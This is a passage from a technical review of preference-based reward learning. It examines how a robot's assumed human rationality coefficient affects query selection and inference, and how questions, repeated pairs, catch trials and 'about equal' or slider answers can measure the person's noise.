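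This kind of error had little effect in the experiments because the learners averaged over their beliefs instead of picking the most likely reward. Suppose the robot gives equal prior probability to 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 seconds. With β̂ = 0.1, the same three answers give each value a probability between 16% and 23%, and the average is 5.3 seconds. The robot learns almost nothing from the answers, but they don't mislead it much. Erring towards a low β̂ is therefore safer for a learner that averages under a sensible prior than for one that reports the most likely reward.

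The second proposition is that the learner becomes more confident as β̂ increases. The proof only compares β̂ = 0 with a very large β̂, and does not show that confidence rises steadily in between. If the robot considers only θ = 5 and θ = 7 and the person accepts a 4-second wait, the two values get probabilities of 43% and 57% when β̂ = 1, but 50% each when β̂ is very large, so confidence can fall as β̂ increases. Over many answers near a tie, confidence does increase with β̂, since the reported variance is proportional to 1/β̂².

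The third proposition holds up better. Its proof shows that when a person makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward is at most exp(−β̂g), where g is how much worse the chosen option is than the best one. If the person with θ = 5 absent-mindedly accepts an 11-second wait, raising β̂ from 1 to 3 lowers the likelihood of θ = 5 from about one in 400 to about one in 66 million. It would then take many correct answers to outweigh the mistake.

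Raising β̂ from 1 to 3 lowers the likelihood of a mistake on a 5.5-second offer only from 38% to 18%. The exponential penalty is therefore mostly a problem on easy questions. When the options are nearly tied, overestimating β causes harm through anchoring and narrow error bars instead.

### Treating systematic bias as noise

Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases. Some were short-sighted, some paid attention mainly to the most intense moments of an experience, and some were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen next. These people chose with β = 1 relative to their distorted values, so the default β̂ matched their noise level and the only error was leaving out the bias.

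Fitting β̂ still reduced regret when demonstrators had either of the first two biases. When both biases were simulated at once, regret was 0.37 with the default, 0.11 with the fitted β̂ and 0.05 with the correct model of the bias. Fitting also helped with comparisons by short-sighted people and with biased feedback in a driving simulator, but it made little difference with emergency stops. For short-sighted demonstrators, lowering the default from 1 to 0.5 brought results closer to the fitted learner's, while raising it to 5 made them worse.

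A lower β̂ can therefore compensate for part of a systematic bias, much as assuming more noise reduced the loss from a wrong preference function. Fitting β̂ did not help with optimism. The best-fitting β̂ varied considerably between rewards, so a value calibrated on known rewards did not transfer well to others. When strong biases made all the candidate rewards explain the behaviour about equally well, no value of β̂ could recover the true reward.

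### Separating query selection from interpretation

Ghosal and colleagues also tested the two uses of β̂ separately, with a learner that could choose between demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. They gave the learner the true coefficients for both uses, for only one, or for neither.

| True β (demonstrations, comparisons, stops) | Assumed β | Where the correct β mattered most |
|---|---|---|
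| 0.1, 10, 1 | 1 for all three | Selecting queries |
| 1, 0.5, 0.1 | 10 for all three | Interpreting answers |
| Comparisons highest, all below the assumed value | Too high for all three | Both |

In the first case, the person gives very poor demonstrations but answers comparisons almost perfectly. A learner that assumes both are equally reliable can't identify comparisons as the better feedback to request. If it does request them, assuming a β of 1 instead of 10 only makes its inferences too cautious. In the second case, the learner still mostly requests demonstrations, which are the person's most reliable feedback, but the β it assumes for them is ten times too high.

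The most informative type of feedback can depend on the value of β, even when β is the same for every type. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations carried the most information when the person was highly rational, but comparisons carried more when the person was very noisy. A noisy demonstrator can take many uninformative paths, whereas a comparison limits the person to two options that the learner chose to be informative.

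The results for query selection are mostly about choosing between types of feedback, so they apply less directly to a system that only asks for comparisons. If the household robot's belief about θ is symmetrical and it can make only one-centimetre offers, its best offer is its current estimate of θ, whatever β̂ it assumes. If it can also vary the number of centimetres, its choice of offer depends more on β̂.

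### A user study with seven people

Ghosal and colleagues tested the same ideas with seven people, aged 21 to 58. The screen showed the reward for each colour, and each participant gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five sets of rewards. The demonstrations were deliberately hard because participants had to steer with the arrow keys at six steps per second, and the marker kept sliding if they did nothing. For comparisons, they had unlimited time and could see how many steps each path spent on each colour.

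For each set of rewards, the researchers fitted β̂ to the person's answers about the other four sets, then compared learning with that value to learning with a default of 1. Fitting reduced regret for demonstrations (p = 0.02) and when the learner could choose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001), but made no detectable difference for comparisons alone (p = 0.34). Participants answered the comparisons almost perfectly, so the default probably underestimated their rationality, which had done little harm in the simulations.

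The study is weak evidence about ordinary preference questions. Participants applied a reward shown on the screen instead of expressing their own preferences, and they had step counts to help them. Someone deciding how long to wait for a little more clearance has no such help when two options are almost equally good. The results also pool 35 trials from only seven people, and trials from the same person are not fully independent.

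### Uncertain queries and unreliable teachers

The simulated teachers in *B-Pref* have a wider range of faults. They compare short clips of a simulated robot, and a neural network learns a reward from their answers while the robot learns to maximize that reward. The network's training always assumes that the answers follow the logistic rule, whichever teacher gives them.

| Teacher | How it answers |
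|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher total reward |
| Stochastic | Follows the logistic rule with β = 1 |
| Mistaken | Picks the better clip but reverses 10% of its answers |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if neither clip earns enough reward |
| Tied | Reports a tie if the two totals are close |
| Myopic | Gives less weight to earlier moments, by a factor of 0.9 per step |

The benchmark changes one thing at a time relative to the oracle, so a drop in performance can be attributed to a particular fault. On two walking and two manipulation tasks, the learning methods often did poorly with the stochastic and mistaken teachers, who give wrong answers. Skipped and tied answers did much less harm. On Quadruped, where a four-legged robot learns to walk, they were more useful than the oracle's answers.

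The researchers also tried a simple correction for wrong answers, training the network to predict the chosen clip with 95% probability instead of 100%. It helped only marginally when the mistaken teacher answered 500 questions about Walker, the other walking task.

The comparison of query-selection rules used one learning method, PEBBLE, on Quadruped. One rule selected pairs for which the network's prediction was closest to 50–50. Another selected pairs for which the predictions of three trained networks differed most. The first rule resembles volume removal. The second is closer to information gain, because the predictions do not differ when all three networks predict 50–50.

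Both uncertainty-based rules led to better walking overall than choosing pairs uniformly at random. Rules that tried to cover the full variety of clips did not improve on random selection. With the tied teacher and 2,000 queries, the uncertainty-based rules received more "equal" answers than the others and still led to better walking.

This last result supports asking about near ties when people can report them. The teacher that reports ties never makes a mistake, and the learner can infer from each "equal" that the two clips have similar rewards. A person who had to pick one would answer almost at random, which would give the learner much less information. The experiment mainly measured how well the robot walked, so an improvement does not mean that the learner's uncertainty was accurate.

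Uncertain queries succeeded here, but in the gambling experiment adaptive questions did worse than random ones. The models in the two studies were wrong in different ways. The gambling learner had the right noise model but only one adjustable parameter, which could not describe the people's preferences. The *B-Pref* networks could approximate the reward reasonably well, but the answers departed from the assumed rule. The comparison suggests that a preference function of the wrong form threatens the advantage of adaptive querying more than faulty answers do. This conclusion is tentative because the studies also differ in their tasks, query rules and measures of success.

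### Newer tests with human labels

In 2026, Zhao and Jun tested their near-tie rule on human preferences between chatbot replies recorded in Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset. They used a fixed language model, Gemma 2, to turn the text into numerical features, and trained only a linear reward on those features. The learner requested labels in batches of 50. Zhao and Jun averaged the results over 50 random splits of the data into training and test sets.

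Their rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than random selection and four other methods. Plain uncertainty sampling, which picks the pairs with the smallest estimated reward differences, was less accurate at first but eventually caught up. *D-optimal design*, which reduces overall uncertainty about the weights without regard to ties, did well early and then improved more slowly. This fits the argument that near ties are the most useful questions once the learner has a rough idea of the reward.

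Zhao and Jun also used each learned reward to pick the best of eight new replies to each of 1,000 prompts, and had two other reward models score the picks. Their rule did better than all five alternatives at each of three labelling budgets, but some of the confidence intervals included zero.

These results agree with the finding in *B-Pref* that uncertain queries can beat random ones when the answers are imperfect, and extend it to labels from real people. Adaptive querying did worse in the gambling experiment but not here, even though a linear reward on fixed features is unlikely to describe human preferences exactly. This does not refute the gambling result, because a linear reward with many features is far more flexible than a single α, and the size of the model error is unknown.

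The test provides little evidence about the danger of overestimating β, because the learner fits the overall size of its weights and so can adjust the steepness of the choice curve to the labels it receives. Each pair also had only one recorded label, and the test labels came from the same dataset. If the annotators shared a habit, such as favouring longer replies whatever their quality, a learner that copied the habit would score better on held-out labels.

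A related approach has been tested in image classification with few labels. *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator* (Shafir, Hacohen and Weinshall, 2025) starts from methods that select typical images to represent the images around them. One wrong label can then misrepresent a whole area, and the method queries elsewhere because it counts that area as covered. The paper's procedure checks for suspicious labels between batches and treats the areas around them as still uncovered, so the learner can query there again. The paper reports that this improved several standard methods on image benchmarks, for different types and rates of label error.

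They also noticed that errors can cluster around images that are inherently hard to label. Their procedure still returns to such areas but gives them less priority, in proportion to the estimated error rate. A preference learner faces a similar cluster of hard questions when options are nearly tied. But an image of a cat has a correct label that a second image nearby can help confirm, whereas a person who is indifferent between two options may have no preference for further questions to uncover.

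## Choosing queries that measure the person's noise

Most systems that learn from choices never measure the rationality coefficient β. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes a fixed β as the standard approach in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chatbots on people's choices between replies. Measuring β requires different queries from the ones that best locate θ.

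### What the answers can reveal

Answers reveal only the product of β and the reward weights. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) concludes that estimating β requires a calibration reward function, a reward function that the learner already knows.

That is true if the overall size of the reward is unknown. The household robot fixed that size by setting the weight on delay to −1, so the person's answers can determine both θ and β. The robot still can't tell whether a shallow curve comes from careless answers or from a person who doesn't much mind waiting. This doesn't affect its predictions of that person's choices, but it would matter if the robot had to weigh one household member's wishes against another's.

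The scale also matters when comparing models of how people choose, because a good model with a badly chosen β can fit worse than a poor one. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) compares a model in which people judge clips of behaviour by the reward collected with one in which they judge by how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. The researchers fitted a separate scaling factor for each model to keep the comparison fair. On 1,812 human preferences, the shortfall model had a log loss of 0.57 and the collected-reward model 0.62, compared with 0.69 for guessing 50–50 every time.

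### How informative each offer is

*Fisher information* measures how sharply the probability of an answer depends on an unknown quantity. With n answers, the standard error of a good estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of n times the information per answer. Let z = β(θ − x), the reward difference in units of the person's noise, and let h(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). One answer to an offer of x seconds then carries

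information about θ = β²h(z),
information about β = z²h(z)/β²,
cross term = z·h(z).

These are the entries of the information matrix in *Numerical Construction of Parameter Maximin D-Optimal Designs for Binary Response Models* (Biedermann and Dette, 2005), rewritten for the robot. At an exact tie, z is 0 and a person with any β says yes half of the time, so the answer carries no information about β.

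The cross term shows how much the effects of θ and β on the answer overlap. If the robot only offers 3 seconds, a high rate of yeses could come from a large θ or a large β. Offers at equal distances on either side of θ have cross terms of opposite sign, which cancel.

The next table gives the offers for a person with θ = 5 and β = 1. The last two columns compare each setting with the best possible one for that unknown.

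| z | Offers for one centimetre | Probability of a yes | Information about θ | Information about β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 s | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| ±1 | 4 s and 6 s | 73%, 27% | 79% | 45% |
| ±1.54 | 3.46 s and 6.54 s | 82%, 18% | 58% | 79% |
| ±2.4 | 2.6 s and 7.4 s | 92%, 8% | 31% | 100% |
| ±4 | 1 s and 9 s | 98%, 2% | 7% | 64% |

The information about β peaks at z = ±2.4, where the person makes a mistake about one time in twelve. Closer to the tie, the answers depend too little on β, and further out, mistakes are too rare to be informative. If the robot needs to estimate both unknowns, the best setting is ±1.54, which minimises the area of the joint confidence region (a criterion called D-optimality). For a normal curve in standard units, the corresponding setting is ±1.14.

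Estimating β takes many answers, even with the best questions. Twenty answers at ±2.4 give a relative standard error of 34%, and reducing it to 10% would take about 230.

Yang and Stufken (2009), in *Support Points of Locally Optimal Designs for Nonlinear Models with Two Parameters*, proved that the robot needs only two symmetric settings for the logistic and normal curves. For any set of offers within a symmetric range, some pair at ±z, with the right share of questions on each side, does at least as well by all the usual criteria. The result also holds when the robot adds a second round of questions, although the best spacing then depends on what it measured in the first. After many near ties, for example, the robot needs information about β more than about θ, and should move its offers outwards towards ±2.4.

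The robot has to choose these offers before it knows θ and β. Biedermann and Dette looked for the pair of offers with the best worst-case performance when each unknown could lie anywhere in a given range. If θ is between 4 and 6 and β is between 1 and 2, the best offers for the logistic curve are 1.02 seconds either side of 5. Assuming that θ and β are in the middle of their ranges gives almost the same distance, 1.03 seconds. This shortcut works less well for the normal curve, where it gives 0.76 seconds and the best distance is 0.51.

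Asking questions at two settings gives the most precise estimates when the curve has the assumed form, but it can't test that form. A curve with a free θ and a free β can match any two rates of yes answers, including those of a person who lapses or favours the first option, so detecting these faults takes further questions.

### Questions that separate the sources of error

**Tasks with a known reward.** The robot can state a value of θ and ask the person to answer accordingly, for instance on behalf of a guest to whom one centimetre is worth 5 seconds. Every reward difference is then known, and the estimate β̂ is the value that maximises

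Σ ln σ(β̂dᵢ),

where dᵢ is the reward difference in favour of the option the person chose. Ghosal and colleagues spread their 20 calibration questions evenly over four known rewards.

Twenty answers can give a poor estimate of β. Suppose each question has a reward difference of 2.4 seconds and the true β is 1. One mistake gives an estimate of 1.23, two give 0.92 and three give 0.72. With no mistakes, which happens 18% of the time, the likelihood keeps rising with β̂ and the estimate is infinite. The robot therefore needs a prior on β, especially since overestimation is the more harmful error.

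Giving people a known reward also changes the task, because applying a stated exchange rate is arithmetic, which may be easier or harder than consulting their own preferences. Ghosal and colleagues say they chose this method for simplicity, and that in practice one could fit β̂ while averaging over an unknown reward.

**Repeated pairs.** If a person says yes with probability p, two independent answers to the same question differ with probability 2p(1 − p). This probability is 50% at a tie, 29% at z = ±1.54 and 15% at z = ±2.4. The robot can therefore estimate the size of z from the rate of disagreement, without knowing which option is better.

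Repeating each of two different offers lets the robot estimate β separately from θ. The log-odds of a yes, ln(p/(1 − p)), equal β(θ − x), so subtracting the log-odds at one offer from those at the other removes θ and leaves β times the difference between the offers in seconds. The robot should ask other questions between repeats, because a person who remembers the earlier answer will look more consistent than they are. Consistent answers can also be inaccurate, as when someone always picks the option on the left.

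Asking the same query in both orders measures the person's position bias, b. The person accepts the offer with probability σ(z + b) when acceptance is shown first and σ(z − b) when it is shown second, so z is half the sum of the two log-odds and b is half their difference. At a true tie (z = 0) with b = 0.4, the person accepts 60% of the time in the first order and 40% in the second.

Swapping the order requires no extra questions, because answers are most informative about b at a tie, where the robot asks most of its questions anyway. Estimating b with a standard error of 0.2 takes about 100 near ties, but the robot doesn't need a precise value to keep the bias out of its estimate of θ. If it uses each order half of the time, the two biases cancel at the tie, and the average curve there is only 4% shallower than the unbiased one.

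The robot can't detect this bias from the slope of the curve. In *Observers can voluntarily shift their psychometric functions without losing sensitivity*, Morgan, Dillenburger and colleagues (2011) told people judging the positions of dots to favour one of the two responses when unsure. The participants' curves shifted sideways, but they judged as precisely as before. Swapping the positions of the options also doesn't correct for a tendency to answer "yes", so the robot should sometimes phrase the question so that "yes" means declining the detour.

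**Very easy pairs.** Lapses limit how often a person can be right, however easy the question. According to *Psychophysical measurements in children*, adaptive procedures typically reveal little about this limit. One remedy is to add *catch trials*, very easy questions that make up a fixed share of the session and whose answers do not affect the difficulty of the next question.

In a short session, very easy questions (catch trials) can detect only severe inattention. Someone who lapses 10% of the time gets 5% of them wrong, so they have a 60% chance of answering ten perfectly. Ruling out a 10% lapse rate with 95% confidence takes about 60 perfect answers. Pooling catch trials from many people gives a better starting assumption about the lapse rate than ten answers from one person.

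A mistake on an easy question isn't always a lapse. Low sensitivity or too narrow a range of stimuli can also cause errors on the easiest item in a test, so *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* counts errors as lapses only if they persist however strong the stimulus is. The robot can check whether mistakes are lapses by asking questions at two levels of ease.

| Person (θ = 5) | Wrong answers at 11 s | Wrong answers at 20 s |
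|---|---|---|
| β = 1, lapses in 10% of answers | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| β = 1/3, no lapses | 12% | 0.7% |

Habits can also look like lapses. *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses* discusses how choices that depend on earlier trials can appear as random errors at the two ends of a fitted curve. The robot should therefore mix easy questions whose right answer is yes with easy questions whose right answer is no, in an unpredictable order, and check whether mistakes repeat the previous answer.

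Comparing all three pairs of options A, B and C tests the link function, at least in principle. Suppose the person values A one second more than B, and B one second more than C. If the link function is logistic, the log-odds of choosing A over C must equal the log-odds of A over B plus the log-odds of B over C. If it is a cumulative normal, the same sum holds with the inverse normal function in place of the log-odds.

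With β = 1, the person picks A over B and B over C 73.1% of the time each. From these rates, the logistic curve predicts that the person picks A over C 88.1% of the time, and the normal curve predicts 89.1%. The robot would need more than 8,000 answers to each pair to separate the predictions by two standard errors. Steps of two seconds reduce this to about 1,200 answers per pair, because the predicted error rates for A over C are then 1.8% and 0.9%, but a lapse rate of 2% would be enough to hide the difference. No single person will answer that many questions, so the robot should assume one of the curves and use its questions for something else.

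Chains are much better at exposing an indifference zone. If the person chooses at random when two options differ by up to one second, A against B and B against C both come out at 50%. Either curve then predicts 50% for A against C, but the person picks A 73% of the time. About 50 answers per pair are enough to show this mismatch. That is still a lot to ask of one person, but it is feasible for a group with similar noise.

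### Learning the reward and the noise together

The robot can learn β and θ at the same time. It can keep a joint belief over both, update it with Bayes' rule after each answer, and sum it over all values of β to get its belief about θ. If β is uncertain, the belief about θ is wider than with β fixed at a single guess.

Mistakes change the belief about β much more than correct answers do. Suppose the robot is already confident that θ is 5, and the person accepts a 3-second wait and declines a 7-second one. These answers favour β = 3 over β = 1 by only 1.3 to 1. Two wrong answers would have favoured β = 1 over β = 3 by more than 2,000 to 1. A few correct answers are therefore no reason to trust someone completely, and the prior on β has a large influence early on.

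Joint inference also can't make up for uninformative questions. If all the offers are exact ties, the belief about β stays at the prior, and the reported uncertainty about θ depends on that prior.

Researchers in psychophysics, the study of how perception depends on physical stimuli, have dealt with the same problem for decades. The *threshold* they estimate corresponds to θ, and the slope to β. According to *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience*, researchers began with staircases, which make the stimulus weaker or stronger depending on the last response. They then developed QUEST, which places each stimulus at the current Bayesian estimate of the threshold. Later methods choose stimuli by how much information they are expected to give about the threshold and slope together.

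Many experimenters still fix the slope in advance. Serrano-Pedraza, Vancleef and colleagues (2020) explain in *Efficient estimation of stereo thresholds* that estimating the slope as well takes many more trials, but that a wrong fixed value can bias the threshold. In *Adaptive stimulus selection for multi-alternative psychometric functions with lapses*, adaptive selection greatly reduced the number of measurements needed, but it failed when the observer lapsed and the model had no lapse term. The paper recommends including the term unless the observer is known never to lapse.

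### Information about everything, or about the reward alone

Once the robot has a joint belief, it can score a question in two ways:

gain about θ and β = H(answer) − average of H(answer | θ, β),
gain about θ alone = H(answer) − average of H(answer | θ).

In the lower formula, the robot predicts the answer for each θ by averaging over its beliefs about β. The difference between the two scores is the information the answer would give about β if θ were known.

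Different scores can lead the robot to ask opposite questions. Suppose the robot has narrowed θ to 4.8 or 5.2 seconds and β to 0.5 or 2, with all four combinations equally likely.

| Offer for one centimetre | Gain about θ and β (bits) | Gain about θ alone (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 0.015 | 0.011 |
| 8 s | 0.090 | 0.0005 |

A robot that seeks information only about θ stays at the tie. If it also seeks information about β, it makes the 8-second offer, which reveals a lot about β but almost nothing about θ.

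The vision researcher Nick Prins proposed the second kind of score in 2013 as the *psi-marginal* method. It keeps the lapse rate in the joint belief but chooses stimuli to reduce uncertainty only about the quantities the experimenter cares about. Earlier methods either fixed the lapse rate, which could bias estimates of the threshold and slope, or used many trials to measure it. Freeing the lapse rate when fitting the data did not remove the bias and could make it worse. Psi-marginal presents very easy stimuli only when they are the best way to learn about the quantities of interest. In Prins's simulations, treating the slope as a nuisance too made the threshold estimate more precise and the slope estimate less precise.

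In *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds*, Chopin, Szinte and colleagues (2026) simulated observers over 60 to 120 trials. Psi-marginal was about as precise with 60 trials as the older psi method was with 120, which supports using it for short sessions. All the methods failed badly when they assumed that performance keeps improving as the stimulus gets stronger but the observer's performance peaked and then fell. A preference learner would face the same problem if the person liked some extra clearance but found too much of it annoying.

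Chopin and colleagues also seem to contradict the advice to err towards a low β̂. For one method, ZEST, they assumed a slope of 2, although the average measured in 71 people was 1, because overestimating the slope reduces bias in the threshold. But their curves start at 50% correct, whereas the robot's start at zero. Their four measures of performance also don't cover whether the reported uncertainty matches the actual error, which is where overestimating β does most harm to a preference learner.

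Scoring by θ alone counts only what the next answer would reveal about θ, so it ignores how learning β now would help the robot interpret later answers. In the example above, the robot would keep asking near ties and remain unsure whether β is 0.5 or 2. That is acceptable if it needs only a good estimate of θ. If it uses its reported uncertainty to decide when to stop asking, it should either score queries by θ and β together, treating only lapses and position bias as nuisances, or set aside some questions for learning β.

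### Choosing among several people

Systems that need many answers usually ask many people, who differ in reliability. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) studied a learner that knows each person's β and chooses whom to ask. They found that a noisier person is sometimes more informative.

A noisier person can be more informative because, as in Chan and colleagues' example, the rate of mistakes reveals how large a reward difference is. The information formula gives the ideal amount of noise: for a fixed reward difference d, β²h(βd) is largest when βd = ±2.4, which is also the best setting for measuring β. If d is 3 seconds, as it is for a 2-second offer when θ is 5, the most informative person has a β of 0.8, and their answer carries about 500 times as much information about θ as an answer from someone with a β of 4. At a tie, a higher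 β is always better. Barnett and colleagues found a matching pattern when they varied the learner's belief. The most rational person was the best choice when the belief was broad or centred on a tie, but a noisier person was better when it was narrow and off-centre.

They tested the rule on simulated restaurant recommendations, with 21 people whose β ranged from 0 to 4 and who all shared the same three weights. For each of 100 questions, the learner received a random pair of restaurants and asked the person whose answer should most reduce its expected error. Averaged over 100 runs, the rule did better than always asking the most rational person, asking someone at random, or always asking a person with β = 1. The chosen β fell during the session, as the learner moved from finding out which restaurant was better to finding out by how much.

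This result depends on the pairs being random. A robot that can choose both the question and the person would learn more by asking the person with β = 4 about a 5-second offer. That offer is a tie, and their answer to it carries about 80 times as much information about θ as the most informative noisy answer to the 2-second offer. Noisier people are useful mainly when the available questions don't include a near tie.

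The advantage also requires knowing β, because the learner infers the size of the reward difference from how often the person errs. Someone with β = 0.8 accepts the 2-second offer 92% of the time. A robot that uses β = 1.6 for that person will infer a reward difference of 1.5 seconds instead of 3, and a θ of 3.5 instead of 5. If the two options were tied, the same mistake would not shift the estimate. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that β may be unknown in practice and may vary with the question, for instance when people are experts on some subjects and not others.

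If everyone shares the same reward, the robot can compare how noisy people are without fixing the reward's scale, because doubling all the weights and halving everyone's β leaves the ratio between any two people's β unchanged. But if their rewards differ, pooling their answers makes disagreement look like noise. Suppose two people both have β = 3, but one has a θ of 4 and the other a θ of 6. Together they accept a 5-second offer half of the time, and the slope of their combined curve there matches that of a single person with β = 0.54. Repeating the question distinguishes the two cases, since each of these people would contradict their own earlier answer only 9% of the time, while someone indifferent to the offer would do so half of the time.

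### A plan for forty questions

The household robot can divide a session of 40 questions as follows.

| Questions | Offer | What the answers measure |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | One centimetre for the current estimate of θ | θ, roughly |
| 24 | One centimetre for 1.54/β̂ seconds less or more than the estimate, 12 on each side | θ, β and position bias |
| 4, spread over the session | One centimetre for 20 s, twice; ten centimetres for 10 s, twice | Severe inattention |

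The robot starts with a low β̂, such as 0.5, to avoid anchoring on early answers, and updates its joint belief after every answer. In each block, it shows acceptance first in half of the queries and balances this order across the two sides.

If β̂ is wrong when the block of 24 begins, the offers will be too close together or too far apart. When the true β is twice the estimate, they fall at z = ±3.1, where each answer carries 91% of the maximum information about β but only 17% of the maximum about θ. When the true β is half the estimate, each answer carries 29% of the maximum information about β and 87% of the maximum about θ. A low β̂ is therefore a good starting point for this block too. The spacing improves as the estimate improves.

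The next table uses large-sample formulas to compare the plan with two alternatives for a person with β = 1. The errors it gives for θ are slightly optimistic because the calculation treats the first 12 questions as exact ties.

| Plan | Standard error of θ | Relative standard error of β |
|---|---|---|
| 40 adaptive near ties | 0.32 s | 52% |
| 12 near ties, 24 at z = ±1.54, 4 easy | 0.39 s | 30% |
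| 12 near ties, 24 at z = ±2.4, 4 easy | 0.46 s | 28% |

The plan makes the error in θ about a quarter larger than asking only near ties would, but it cuts the error in β by more than 40%. Moving the 24 offers out to ±2.4 gains little, because it loses more precision about θ than it adds about β. It also makes the estimate of β more sensitive to lapses that the robot hasn't modelled. For a person with β = 1 who lapses 10% of the time, the slope at a tie corresponds to a β of 0.9. Offers at ±1.54 would give an estimate of 0.86, and offers at ±2.4 would give 0.81.

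The plan measures the remaining noise parameters only roughly. The standard error of the position bias b is about 0.39, so the robot could not distinguish a bias of 0.4 from none, but the balanced order keeps the bias from shifting θ. With four easy questions, the robot has a 68% chance of seeing at least one mistake from a person who answers half of all questions at random, but only a 19% chance if the person answers 10% at random. The robot should therefore take its prior for this lapse rate from other people's sessions.

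All 24 calibration offers involve one centimetre, like the near ties. If noise grows with the differences between the options, as in the phone-plan experiments, a β measured on one-centimetre offers will be too high for ten-centimetre ones.

After the session, the robot should keep averaging over β instead of fixing it at the best estimate. If the true β is 30% below that estimate, k is 1.43, and in a long run of near ties a nominal 95% interval would contain θ only 78% of the time. When the robot asks about another trade-off, such as noise against speed, it can combine the sessions to estimate one lapse rate for the person, as Prins recommends for experiments with several conditions. But it should measure β again, because the new comparison may be easier or harder to judge.

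## Asking for strength of preference, confidence or "about equal"

The forty-question plan places 24 questions away from the tie because yes-or-no answers reveal the size of a reward difference only through how often the person makes mistakes. A person can also report the size by saying how strongly they prefer an option, how sure they are, or that the two are about equal. These graded answers carry more information, but the robot needs a model of what the person means by each grade.

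Suppose the person with θ = 5 estimates the reward difference in seconds, with a random error. If the error has a logistic distribution and the person says yes whenever the estimate is above zero, their answers follow the usual rule with β = 1. The person could also report more of the estimate, for instance by saying "about equal" when it is within 1 second of zero and "definitely" when it is more than 3 seconds away. The table gives the Fisher information about θ in one answer, for a robot that knows these thresholds.

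| What the person reports | Offer at 5 s (a tie) | Offer at 2 s | Offer at 11 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 0.25 | 0.045 | 0.0025 |
| Yes, about equal or no | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.007 |
| Five grades, from definitely yes to definitely no | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.045 |
| The impression itself, in seconds | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

When two options are tied, even a perfect report of the person's impression gives only a third more information than a yes or no. On the 2-second offer, an answer on a five-grade scale gives six times as much information as a yes or no. Graded answers therefore weaken active querying's tendency to choose near ties.

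### Two models of "about equal"

P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper proposed in 1967 that people report a tie when their impression falls within a threshold δ of zero:

P(yes) = σ(β(d − δ)),
P(no) = σ(−β(d + δ)),
P(about equal) = 1 − P(yes) − P(no).

Bıyık and colleagues use the same formula for robots, although they credit a later paper on indifference. Roger Davidson's model of 1970 has no threshold. It gives the three answers probabilities in the proportions

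yes : about equal : no = e^(βd/2) : ν : e^(−βd/2),

where a larger ν means more ties. With β = 1 and δ = 1, Rao and Kupper's model predicts "about equal" 46% of the time at an exact tie. Davidson's model gives the same figure when ν is 1.72, but the two diverge as the options move apart.

| Offer | Rao-Kupper: yes, about equal, no | Davidson: yes, about equal, no |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 27%, 46%, 27% | 27%, 46%, 27% |
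| 4 s | 50%, 38%, 12% | 41%, 43%, 15% |
| 2 s | 88%, 10%, 2% | 70%, 27%, 3% |

The difference matters if the robot discards the "about equal" answers. Under Davidson's model, the remaining answers still follow the logistic rule with the same β, so the robot loses data but makes no error. Under Rao and Kupper's model, the remaining answers come from stronger impressions and are more reliable than the rule predicts. If the robot fitted β to those answers for options with nearly equal rewards, it would get about 1.46 when the true value is 1.

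Under Rao and Kupper's model, P(about equal) is a constant times P(yes) × P(no), so one "about equal" gives the same evidence about θ as a yes and a no to the same question. In the example where the robot gives 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 seconds equal prior probability and offers a 4-second wait, a yes made 7 and 9 the most likely values. An "about equal" gives the five values probabilities of 10%, 39%, 39%, 10% and 2%, which makes the extremes on both sides less likely than before.

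### When the interface forces a choice

If the robot accepts only yes or no, the person has to turn those 46% of answers into a yes or a no. This is the gradual indifference described in the earlier sections. Choosing by coin flip flattens the curve to an effective k of 1.27, and defaulting to yes raises the learned θ from 5 seconds to 6.

An "about equal" button removes the default and recovers the information lost to the coin flips. For an exact tie, both models imply that the button multiplies the information about θ by the reciprocal of the share of decided answers, here 1/0.54 = 1.86.

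In Bıyık and colleagues' four simulated tasks, adding the "about equal" button reduced the number of wrong answers and sped up learning. To test whether the "about equal" answers themselves helped, they ran a version that ignored them. This slowed learning in driving, tossing and the Fetch arm task, but made little difference in the linear system. In another test, they drew each simulated person's threshold at random between 0 and 2 and told the learner only that it was not negative. The button still beat forced choice, though less clearly than when the learner knew the threshold. Their human participants always had to choose, so the study cannot show whether real people press the button as the formula predicts.

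A wrong threshold can distort the estimate unless the offers are balanced around θ. If the robot makes every offer at 4 seconds and assumes a threshold of 2 when the true one is 1, it learns a θ of 5.8. The "about equal" button also doesn't let the robot measure β from near ties, because a 46% share of "about equal" answers fits β = 1 with δ = 1 exactly as well as β = 2 with δ = 0.5.

### Sliders

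Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, replaced the buttons with a slider that runs from −1, a strong preference for one robot path, to 1, a strong preference for the other. In their model, a person without noise puts the slider at

position = d/S, cut off at −1 and 1,

where S is the reward difference at which this person's preference counts as strong. They write S as a fraction α of the largest difference between any two available paths. A real person's position also has a normally distributed error, which the model adds before rounding to the nearest notch. With a notch of 1 the slider has only three positions, and the model becomes one of choice with an "about equal" option.

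The robot doesn't know S and infers it along with the reward. If S is 10 seconds, the person with θ = 5 answers a 2-second offer with 0.3. A robot that assumed S was 20 would infer a difference of 6 seconds and a θ of 8. An 8-second offer reveals the error, because the person answers it with −0.3. The two answers are equal and opposite, so the position crosses zero halfway between the two offers, at 5 seconds, whatever S is.

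Wilde and colleagues chose queries in two ways. One used information gain, summed over every possible slider position. In the other, called maximum regret, they looked for two plausible users whose ideal paths would suit each other badly, and showed those two paths.

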